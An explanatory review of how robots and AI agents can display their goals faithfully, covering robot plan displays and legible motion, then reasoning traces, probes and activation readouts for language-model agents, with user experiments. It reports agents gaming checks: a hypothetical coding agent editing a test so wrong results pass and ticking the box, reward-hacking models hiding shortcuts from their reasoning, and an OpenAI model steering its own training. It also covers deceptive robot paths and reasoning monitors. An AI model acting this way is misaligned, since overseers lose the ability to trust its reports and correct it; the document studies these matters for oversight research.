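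Hiding the lower branches of the tree reduces the detail further. Theodorou and colleagues justify this for the general public by citing a field study by Tullio and colleagues, in which people without technical training could grasp basic ideas about machine learning but neither understood nor remembered information about sensors. Theodorou and colleagues also suggest matching the detail to the robot's purpose. The trained operator of a military robot needs as much information as possible because the consequences of mistakes are so serious, while a visitor talking to a robot receptionist may prefer a simple overview.

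But ordinary users may want fine detail if they can act on it. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people gave a robot written instructions for household jobs such as setting a table. They rated a version that let them see and edit the list of basic movements the robot would carry out as more transparent than one with no visible plan. Some used the list to find where the robot's plan differed from what they had meant. The comparison does not separate the effect of seeing the plan from that of editing it. Still, a list of small movements is probably more useful to someone who can change it than to a visitor watching R5 over a barrier.

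### Robots that mutter

A screen doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere, and many robots have nowhere to put one. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) tried speech instead. Their vocalisation algorithm turns the execution of a reactive plan into speech, so the robot announces its behaviour as the planner selects it.

The main difficulty is that R5 plans much faster than it could speak. At roughly 150 words a minute, a typical human speaking rate, a robot could say about 25 six-word sentences a minute. R5 completes 480 planning cycles in that time, so about 95% of them would go unreported even if every sentence described a different one. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing which events to mention, and it should avoid repeating "I am roaming" every cycle. It also has to handle reports that go out of date before the robot finishes saying them. A six-word sentence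 takes 2.4 seconds, and by then R5 would have nearly finished backing away from the bucket.

Wortham and Rogers found that speech helped people understand the robot about as much as a screen did. In the 2018 doctoral thesis *Using Other Minds*, Wortham adds that a talking robot made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood it, and suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

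The wording probably matters more in speech than in a diagram. *Behaviora* (2026) describes a robot that expresses its internal steps as "inner speech", such as "I am not fully certain of the distance yet." For the demonstration, the developers wrote a fixed phrase for each step, so every sentence corresponded to something in the program. They suggest that a language model could compose the phrases instead. This would sound more natural, but the model might add a reason or a hesitation that isn't in the robot's plan, and a listener couldn't tell.

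When a robot describes its plan in speech, the designer must also decide what it mentions first. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) asked people to imagine meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. The robot's plan was to collect two objects and leave by one of several doors. Participants read the plan one step at a time and tried to work out what the robot was doing. When the most informative steps came first, their hit ratio reached 0.85 after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. With one simpler ordering they needed half of the plan to do as well, and with another they needed almost all of it. The robot needs a complete plan in advance for this method, so it would not work for R5.

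### A plan on a phone

ABOD3 needs a computer and a monitor. Its developers considered putting it on robots' built-in screens, but they would have needed a new version for every type of robot, and many robots have no screen. In *Robots That Make Sense*, Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham (2019) therefore moved it to Android phones as ABOD3-AR, which uses augmented reality to add computer graphics to the live picture from the phone's camera.

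The user points the phone at R5 and draws a yellow rectangle around it. The software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and draws the plan beside the robot, with a line connecting the two. The developers first tried a tracking method that learned the robot's appearance from every view it had seen, but this used so much memory that the app crashed on older phones, so they settled on a method that stores only one description of the robot.

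R5 still sends its data to the Instinct Server, which filters out the low-level events and passes the rest to any number of phones. Because a phone's screen is small, at first the app shows only the high-level parts of the plan, with a priority number beside each drive. Tapping a drive opens the branch beneath it and hides the other drives. Engineers can also display the raw text from the server.

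The app shows the robot and its plan in the same picture, so the viewer need not look back and forth as with a separate monitor. It is also useful when the robot looks stuck, because R5's planner keeps selecting actions even then. But only people who have the app and choose to use it will see the plan, a weakness it shares with the information on request that the EPSRC drafters had in mind.

### MiRo's moods

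R5 looks like a machine, with its wires and circuit boards exposed, while MiRo resembles a small mammal and wags its tail when petted. *A window into the robot 'mind'* (2019), by Buxton, Kerdegari and colleagues, describes a live display for MiRo. Tony Prescott, one of the designers, doubted that people would see robots as tools just because the machinery was visible.

MiRo's control system is a much simplified model of a mammal's brain, in which several possible actions compete. It has no written list of drives like R5's. The display has four coloured panels, joined by arrows that show how the parts affect one another.

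The action panel shows how strongly the current situation favours each action, along with the output of a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing what to do. By default this model holds back every action, then releases one. It should release a single action decisively even when the situation strongly favours several actions or none. The attention panel shows what the robot's cameras see, and users can click it to open a map of the objects that stand out, such as MiRo's toy ball. A third panel shows an internal clock that drives a daily cycle of sleep. The last shows emotion, mood and sleepiness as positions on a two-dimensional chart.

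This display gives viewers some information that R5's public screen does not. If MiRo approaches a ball, the viewer can see that the ball stood out in the camera image, that "approach" was the most strongly favoured action, and by how much. But the display is also harder to read, because the viewer has to interpret several changing charts at once.

Buxton and colleagues hope that the display will help teach people how brains work and will "refute beliefs that MiRo is truly conscious". The panel that reports the robot's mood could undermine the second aim. A viewer might see the numbers change and conclude that MiRo's mood is just arithmetic, or might take the panel as confirmation that the robot has moods. Buxton and colleagues also suggest that people who see a model of a brain produce animal-like behaviour may start to think of their own minds in more mechanical terms. In that case, the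 display could make MiRo seem more mechanical but no less like a person. They left these questions to future experiments.

MiRo's appearance may also distract people from the display. When Wortham put a simple bee-like cover on his robot, the cover drew attention away from the measures meant to explain the robot.

### Showing a goal by moving

A robot can also reveal its goal through the way it moves, without a screen or speech. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion, which people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable when it matches what observers would expect if they already knew the goal, and legible when it lets observers who do not know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. If two cups stand close together, reaching straight for one is predictable but not very legible, because observers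 cannot tell which cup the hand is heading for until late in the movement.

The legibility score measures how soon an observer would identify the true goal, G*. At each time t, the observer assigns G* a probability based on the path so far. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities over the whole movement, which lasts for a time T:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

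The weight f(t) is largest at the start and falls to zero at the end, so a clue counts for more in the first second than in the last. Researchers still use this score, for example in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026).

The probabilities come from a simple model of the observer, who assumes that the robot prefers efficient paths. If the hand has reached a point Q, then for each possible goal G:

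P(G | path to Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[cost of path so far + lowest cost from Q to G]) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from start to G)

P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand, and the cost can be the length of the path. The formula compares the route through Q with the best route the robot could have taken to that goal, and gives the goal a higher probability when the hand has made a smaller detour.

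In an invented example, two cups stand 20 cm apart, 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one to the left of centre and one to the right. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup. An observer at first thinks both cups equally likely to be the goal, and each 5 cm of path adds one unit of cost. Both cups are equally far from the starting point, and the path so far is the same whichever cup is the goal, so most of the formula cancels, leaving P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/5)), where d is how many centimetres closer the hand is to the right cup than to the left.

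The straight reach is 41 cm long. The curved reach swings out to the right before coming back in to the cup. The hand is 10 cm to the right of centre when it has moved 10 cm forward, and 15 cm to the right at 20 and 30 cm forward. At 10 cm forward, the hand is 30 cm from the right cup and 36 cm from the left, so P(right) is 0.77. The table gives the probability at five equally spaced moments.

| Moment | Weight | Straight reach | Curved reach |
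|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 4 (at the cup) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.60** | **0.71** |

An observer who wants to be 75% sure before reaching for the other cup can act at moment 1 if the robot curves, but has to wait until after moment 2 if it goes straight. However, the curved path is about 13% longer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score predictability as e to the power of minus the cost, which makes the curved path only about a third as predictable as the straight one.

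A weakness of the formula is that it never counts a detour against the robot, because the path so far cancels out. If the hand lurched a metre to the right in the first quarter of the movement, the imaginary observer would be 98% sure that it was reaching for the right-hand cup, but a real person might think the arm was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the path may stray from what people expect, and found that motion beyond this limit made people less sure of the robot's intent.

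Working out a whole path in advance also takes too long when a person and a robot share control from moment to moment. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) instead scores each small movement. It divides the movement's probability if the robot's inferred goal is right by its probability under the most easily confused alternative, then takes the logarithm. A negative score means the movement would suggest the wrong goal. The inferred goal is the robot's guess at what its user wants, so a legible movement gives the user a chance to notice that the robot has misunderstood.

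Movement can convey much less than a screen. It suits a choice between a few visible objects, and the observer has to know the options and stand where they can see the curve. It could not show why R5 has stopped.

Legible motion is also not faithful in the way that ABOD3 is. The planner chooses a path to produce a belief in the observer, and it can produce a false belief as well as a true one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) reverses the same score to plan paths that hide a robot's goal for as long as possible or suggest a decoy. In one example, the robot heads towards the decoy before curving away to its real goal. People who had learned to rely on a robot's legible movements would probably be the easiest to fool.

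## Tests of whether a language-model agent's displayed goals are its real ones

R5's screen can show its goals because an engineer gave each goal its own entry in the program. A language-model agent has no such entries. It consists mainly of billions of numbers, set during training, which it uses to compute the next word or software command from the text so far. Designers of a display must therefore either have the model write down its goals or infer them from its internal computations, and both methods can produce a goal that isn't the one driving the agent's behaviour.

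An agent may do more than carry out the user's instruction, so displaying that instruction may not be enough. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed the model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in small mazes drawn in text. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A display reading "reach the goal square" would have been true, but it would not have explained the detours towards the key.

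### Plans that the agent writes

Many coding agents show a checklist while they work. Suppose a developer asks such an agent to repair an online shop whose tax calculation fails a test. A typical design works like this:

1. The agent's standing instructions tell the model to write a list of steps first. It writes "find the fault", "correct the tax calculation" and "run the tests", and the interface shows each step beside an empty box.
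2. The software adds this list to the text that the model reads at every later step.
3. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text.
4. When the model outputs a command to tick a box, the interface ticks it.

The list can influence the agent, because the model keeps reading it, but nothing forces the agent to follow it. If the model can't find the fault, it might change the test so that the wrong tax passes, and then tick "correct the tax calculation". The developer would see three ticks and a passing test. A tick shows only that the model generated it, whereas a box on R5's screen lights up because the planner has called that part of the plan.

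The agent may also abandon its plan for a good reason, such as finding that the fault is in a different file, but not update the list. The developer then sees an outdated plan.

Designers can close part of this gap. The software could tick "run the tests" automatically when the test program finishes, whatever the model outputs. It could also carry out the listed steps directly, so that the list is the plan. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that does this for reasoning. A language model translates a question into a short program, and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer reached the answer, though not of why the model wrote that program. The method suits arithmetic and logic, but Young notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program.

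Researchers can test whether an ordinary checklist is faithful by changing it. They could delete "run the tests" halfway through the job and see whether the agent still runs the tests. If it does, that item was not what caused it to run them. Lanham and colleagues did something similar with written reasoning, cutting it short or inserting mistakes. According to Young, they found that the effect on the final answer varied greatly by task.

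### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. The model produces each word from the text before it, including this reasoning trace, so the trace can shape the answer. But most of the computation behind each word never appears as text. A trace can therefore leave out something that affected the answer, or give reasons that had little to do with it.

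Chatbot users often see the model's reasoning trace scroll by before the answer, as Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) points out. Other products show a summary. If a second model writes the summary, an important detail can be lost either when the first model writes its trace or when the second shortens it. In the tax example, the trace might include "It would be quicker to make the test accept this value." A summary that reduced this to "Updating the tests" would be accurate, but it would remove the developer's best chance of catching the shortcut.

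Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by planting a hint in the question. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not assume that a longer trace was more faithful.

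Those tests covered only two models, both now old. Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1 again for comparison. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the trace openly relied on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted the rate.

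The results varied a good deal with the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth hint because it only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, so it contains no text for a trace to mention. The last column gives the results of a second method, which searched each trace for telltale phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Faithful, according to the judge | Faithful, according to the phrase search and panel |
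|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

So the traces were least likely to reveal the effect of social pressure, which is the influence ordinary users are most likely to exert without meaning to. For example, a user who mentions that she thinks a mole is harmless, and then reads two paragraphs of medical reasoning that reach the same conclusion, may mistake them for an independent second opinion.

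The phrase search and the judge disagree most about the professor hint. A trace can mention the professor's view, promise to work the problem out independently and then arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as faithful because the hint appears in the text. The judge had to decide whether the argument depended on the hint, which is harder but closer to what a user needs to know. Because the methods disagree this much, no single percentage can be quoted as a model's faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks that more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser definition of mentioning a hint could all have contributed to the difference.

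Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for hint-related words, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress in their answers what they recognise in their reasoning. That may be too strong, because the questions required the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer has little room for an admission. Either way, a product that shows only the answer hides most of the evidence that a hint influenced the model.

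*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses standard questions with no planted hints. This avoids the objection that hints are artificial and that models leave them out only because nobody writes about such things in ordinary reasoning. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, if a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one of its arguments can't be what produced the answer. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

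### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can unintentionally make a reasoning trace less faithful. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models sometimes exploit this by reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, as the coding agent does when it edits the test. Developers want to penalise these shortcuts, but if the grader can read the reasoning trace, a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it.

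*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) reports that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

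If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that were hidden roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. OpenAI had seen much the same in 2025. According to Naru News, when researchers penalised a model's reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it cites the accident as an example of why.

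A company that uses its model's reasoning as a goal display will want that reasoning to look good. It could train the model until the reasoning contains nothing alarming, but the display would then be much less useful as a warning.

### Turning activations into a dashboard

A display can also use the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, instead of the text the model writes. To interpret activations, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a label from them.

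*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early live display built this way for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot.

1. They had language models invent 13,900 conversations with users of known age, gender, education or social class.
2. At the end of each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the chatbot's activations at its last word. Each layer supplied 5,120 numbers.
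3. They trained a probe for each category, such as "older adult". The probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results to get a total s, and converts s into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).
4. During a real chat, the system takes new readings as the conversation goes on. The dashboard shows the likeliest category for each trait, with a percentage.

A layer with three activations instead of 5,120 illustrates the third step. If the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 1, then s is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, and the dashboard would show 86%.

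The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on invented conversations that were not in their training data. With 19 real people, accuracy on age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. Averaged over all turns, it was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. Probes that are accurate on invented data may therefore be noticeably less accurate in use, especially for some users.

A dashboard reading can be wrong about the user and still accurately show what is driving the chatbot's responses, which is what faithfulness requires. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. The reading was wrong about him, but it apparently showed what was driving the suggestions.

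Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by pushing the activations towards one category or another and checking whether the answers changed to match. When they set the user's social class to low, the chatbot stopped mentioning direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none. When they pushed along the directions that the display probes had learned, a judging model matched the altered answers to the intended category in 80% to 93% of cases. A second set of probes, trained on a different part of the conversation, was slightly worse at reading the traits but better at controlling the answers, raising the match rate to between 93% and 100%.

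The dashboard shows the chatbot's picture of the user but not the chatbot's goals. A reading of "lower class" could help explain why a chatbot recommends a cheap hotel, but the user still could not tell from it whether the chatbot is trying to save her money or to fill rooms for an advertiser.

Chen and colleagues compare their prototype to early fuel gauges in cars, which swung wildly but could still show whether there was any petrol left. The comparison is fair for a prototype, but a steady "86%" on a screen lacks the swinging that made the gauges' unreliability obvious.

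### Readings of goals and plans

In more recent work that comes closer to examining goals, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the activations of their maze-solving agent. One probe tried to reconstruct the whole maze as the model represented it. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position, even in the largest mazes. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, about 58% would have been sensible in the reconstructed one. Someone who could see the reconstruction, and not just the real maze, would often be able to tell that the agent was lost rather than pursuing a different goal.

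Another probe predicted the agent's coming moves. After the model had written its reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Its best score for getting all of the next five moves right was only 7.3%. That is far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance, but a screen that used this probe to list the next five moves would contain at least one error more than nine times out of ten.

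After the model had reasoned, the probes could identify its next move more easily, but the accuracy of the maze map they recovered fell from about 75% to 60%. A dashboard that took readings only before or only after reasoning would therefore miss part of the plan.

A deeper problem with calling the first probe's output the agent's goal is that the probe was trained to find the square the maze marks as the goal. The model needs to represent that square whether or not it is heading there, so if the agent went after the useless key, the probe would probably still point to the marked square. It would be detecting something that usually coincides with the agent's goal, and it would fail in the cases where a user most needs it.

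*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) separates two questions that this example combines: whether information is present in a network's activations, and whether the network uses it. A successful probe establishes only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in their agent, its choices shifted only if they replaced them in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probes took readings had no effect. They consider it an open question whether the information their probes found causes the agent's behaviour.

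*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives a clear example of a model holding information without acting on it. A probe on a small model, Qwen-3B, identified with perfect accuracy whether the sender of a message wanted recognition or an evaluation, while a program that used only the words of the message did no better than chance. Yet when someone shares a first finished creative project, models tend by default to suggest improvements. A display reading "user wants recognition" would accurately report information inside the model but mislead the user about the response she was about to get.

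*Progress Probes P²* (2026) applies probes to π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, to monitor the robot's progress as it runs. ABOD3's boxes could not show the workings of this kind of network. Progress is one of the things Theodorou and colleagues wanted users to be able to see, but a robot can make good progress on the wrong task.

### Reading words the model has not written

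A probe can find only the labels its trainers chose in advance, so it would miss a goal nobody had thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents a more open-ended method, which identifies the concepts a model is poised to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the name J-space for the collection of internal patterns that represent these concepts. The patterns can appear even when the corresponding words are in neither the answer nor the written reasoning.

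Wallstreetcn's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* describes a tool that calculates a direction in a model's activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. The more strongly the activations point in a word's direction, the more likely the model is to produce that word, so the few strongest words serve as a rough list of what the model is working with.

The tests included changing the model's internal representations, which a simple probe study does not do. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick a sport silently and then name it. The tool showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, Claude answered "rugby". They also asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared partway through the processing, although it was in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from eight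 to six. In these cases the display would have shown something the model was actually using.

This is the best evidence so far that a readout can be faithful, but the readout is not yet a display of goals. It is a list of words, which the user has to interpret. If "delete" and "backup" appeared while an agent was tidying a company's files, the user would not know whether it was about to delete the backup or was taking care to keep it. The readout can also miss a good deal of the model's behaviour. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity, and when the researchers blanked it out, Claude could still write fluently, judge the sentiment of a text and look up facts in a passage, although it almost lost the ability to reason in several steps.

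Another approach is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to read activations and describe them in sentences. Its output would suit ordinary users much better than a list of words, but it has the same weakness as reasoning traces. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles on models that each had a hidden concept. Some oracles that had been trained further failed to name the concept, even though a probe could still find it in the oracle's own activations.

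### What a careful reader can conclude

The usual advice to users, to pay more attention, works only if the display is faithful. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and takes a shortcut in 100 of them, and a very careful user reads every trace and spots every shortcut mentioned. The totals below are invented, but they use the shares of unmentioned shortcuts from the start and end of Google's training run.

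| | Silent share 11.2% | Silent share 36.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the user catches | 89 | 64 |
| Shortcuts the user misses | 11 | 36 |
| Chance that a task with a clean trace hides a shortcut | 1.2% | 3.9% |

In the second column, the user misses three times as many shortcuts through no fault of her own. The agent would seem to her to have improved, because she catches only 64 shortcuts instead of 89. A colleague who never reads traces and knows only that one task in ten involves a shortcut may well be warier than she is. To correct her over-trust, she would have to check the work itself. Reading the traces more closely wouldn't help, because nothing in the clean ones distinguishes the 36 tasks with shortcuts from the 900 without.

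The same figures still support showing traces. Even in the second column, a clean trace lowers the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 3.9%, and the user has caught 64 shortcuts that she would otherwise have had to find by inspecting the work. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a trace can be useful to a monitor without mirroring the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for.

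OpenAI's 2025 experiments support this. In one form of cheating, a model ended a program's tests early so that they appeared to pass. Naru News reports that a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. These figures leave out false alarms, which would matter a lot to a person who had to deal with each one. They also probably overstate how many cases a human reader would catch, since people get bored and an automated monitor does not.

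Traces can also reveal things that nobody was testing for. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape future models. In some cases it avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and in others it asked for its output to be left out of training. Someone who saw only its finished work would have had little reason to suspect that this reasoning had influenced it.

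Hint tests may understate how much an agent's trace reveals about its goals. A model can copy a planted answer without mentioning it, but an agent that works on a task for hours has to keep track of what it has tried and what comes next, and it has to write much of that down. A plan to deceive the user over 50 steps should therefore be harder to leave out of the trace than a hint such as a professor's suggested answer.

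This argument is sound as long as models need text for complicated reasoning, and they may need it less and less. In one of the tests that Wallstreetcn describes, Claude copied out an unrelated sentence while working out three squared minus two. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activations, but neither appeared in what it wrote. That calculation was simple, but in September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model reason outside the usual written sequence of steps. The more a model reasons this way, the less a user can learn about its plans from its trace, even if everything in the trace is true.

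## Experiments with people who watch or share control of a robot

R5's screen accurately shows what its planner is doing, so false information on the screen is not the cause when viewers misunderstand the robot. But the display is of little use if people misread it. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested the display on people who did not know the robot, first with a video and then with R5 itself.

### Two experiments with R5

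For the online experiment, Wortham and colleagues divided 45 people into two groups with similar numbers of programmers and similar numbers of men and women. Everyone watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. The video shown to 23 of them also included the simplified ABOD3 display, in which R5's six drives lit up in time with its movements. Nobody explained the display to them.

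The viewers then said whether the robot was thinking, how intelligent it was and whether they understood what it was trying to do. They also described in their own words what its task was, why it stopped every so often, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group each viewer was in, scored each answer 0 if it was wrong or missing, 1 if it was partly right and 2 if it was right. The question about stopping was ambiguous, so only the other three counted towards the score, out of 6, for the accuracy of the viewer's mental model.

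The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol, with 55 adult visitors. They sat by the pen, watched R5 for at least three minutes and filled in much the same questionnaire on paper. A large monitor showed the display during some periods but not others.

| | Online, no display | Online, display | Science centre, no display | Science centre, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
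| Number of people | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy of mental model (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Said R5 was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

The display made people's mental models more accurate in both experiments. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, was 0.0065 online and 0.0013 at the science centre. The display did not significantly change how intelligent people thought the robot was in either experiment.

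The gains in accuracy were about 0.86 and 0.92 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), an early report of the online experiment, gives an effect size of only 0.53. That number appears to be the standard error of the difference, printed in the wrong place, since the effect size calculated from the report's means and standard deviations is 0.86.

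The prediction that a goal display gives people more accurate mental models therefore has good support, though some of the gain may come from reading the labels. A viewer who sees "Detect Human" light up whenever the coloured lights flash can read most of the answer to one of the questions off the screen. Visitors to the science centre could keep watching the screen while they wrote their answers. A display is meant to give people this information, but a harder test would be to switch it off and then ask them what R5 will do when it meets a bucket.

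In the science-centre experiment, the researchers turned the display on for some periods and off for others, rather than assigning visitors at random. The 27 visitors who saw the display were younger on average than the 28 who did not (40 against 48), and more of them had a degree in science, technology, engineering or maths (nine against five). These differences could explain part of the gain, but probably not much of it, because the gain was almost as large online, where the groups were matched.

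The paper also contains two numerical slips. First, it gives 55 degrees of freedom for the science-centre tests, but two groups totalling 55 people have 53. Correcting this barely changes the p-values. Second, its table gives a score range of 0 to 6 for the science centre. The maximum should have risen to 8, because Wortham and colleagues reworded the question about stopping for that experiment and included the answers in the score. An average of 3.52 is 59% of a maximum of 6, but 44% of a maximum of 8. The abstract of Wortham's thesis says that accuracy never passed 59% in any of his experiments, which suggests that he used a maximum of 6.

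### What viewers still got wrong

Some people evidently learned a lot from the display, while others learned very little. In both experiments, the standard deviation of the accuracy scores was about 1.4 without the display and about 2.1 with it.

Wortham and colleagues quote several people with technical degrees who had seen the display and still misunderstood the robot. One thought R5 was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into the bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. Both had watched a screen that legibly showed the names of all R5's drives, none of which involves maps, throwing or pictures.

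The Sleep drive is an even clearer case of people missing the right answer on the screen. In the video, the Sleep box lit up every time R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one of the 23 people who saw the display realised that this was why it stopped. At the science centre, the researchers asked more precisely why it stopped "when all its lights go out", and six of the 55 visitors answered correctly. People may not have taken the word "Sleep" literally, or they may have been watching the robot instead of the monitor.

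### Whether confidence outran understanding

At the science centre, 89% of the visitors who saw the display said they understood R5's objective, although their average accuracy was 59%. The two figures measure different things, since a visitor could know that R5 was looking for people without knowing why it stopped or what its lights meant. The gap between them therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the display made visitors overconfident.

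Still, 24 of the 27 visitors who saw the display said they understood, and those 24 averaged at most just under 4 out of 6. Their average would be that high only if the other three all scored zero.

In the online experiment, the display raised accuracy from 31% to 57%, while the share of people who said they understood hardly changed. The gap between claimed understanding and accuracy therefore shrank from 37 percentage points to 17, whereas at the science centre it grew from 18 to 30. Wortham and colleagues suggest that when people see the real robot, its objective may be more puzzling without a display and more obvious with one, but they say this needs further work. Comparing each person's claimed understanding with their own accuracy would be a good start.

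Two-thirds of the online group without a display said they understood R5, which is also a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on what people say they understand. In *SHRIMP*, where people could see and edit a robot's list of movements, 19 participants said that seeing the list helped them understand the plan. Their answers are useful to a designer but don't show whether they understood it correctly.

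In NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, a phone app drew a robot's destination, route and safety zone over the camera picture, and 58 participants answered questions about where the robot was going and which areas would stay clear. They scored 86.5% on average, and over 96% said the app improved their understanding. The score is much higher than anyone achieved with R5, probably because a pin on the destination directly shows where the robot is going. But NYU Tandon gives no score for people without the app, so it is hard to say how much the display contributed.

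### "Is the robot thinking?"

According to Bryson's argument, people who see a machine's workings should attribute less mind to it. Wortham and colleagues likewise expected people who saw the display to describe R5 in less human terms. Instead, 15 of the 23 people who saw the display online said the robot was thinking, compared with eight of the 22 who did not see it.

The evidence for this increase is weak. The p-value was 0.050, which is the usual threshold, and one different answer would have raised it above that. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to yes-or-no answers from small groups, gives about 0.08. At the science centre, the difference was in the same direction but only about a third as large, and could easily have been due to chance.

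Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume it is easy to get around a room, so the number of steps R5 goes through surprises them. This would explain why they rated it no more intelligent, since a machine can take many steps to do something simple. But visitors to the science centre saw the same kind of display and should have been just as surprised. The researchers note that when the robot was physically present, the answers in both groups moved towards 50–50.

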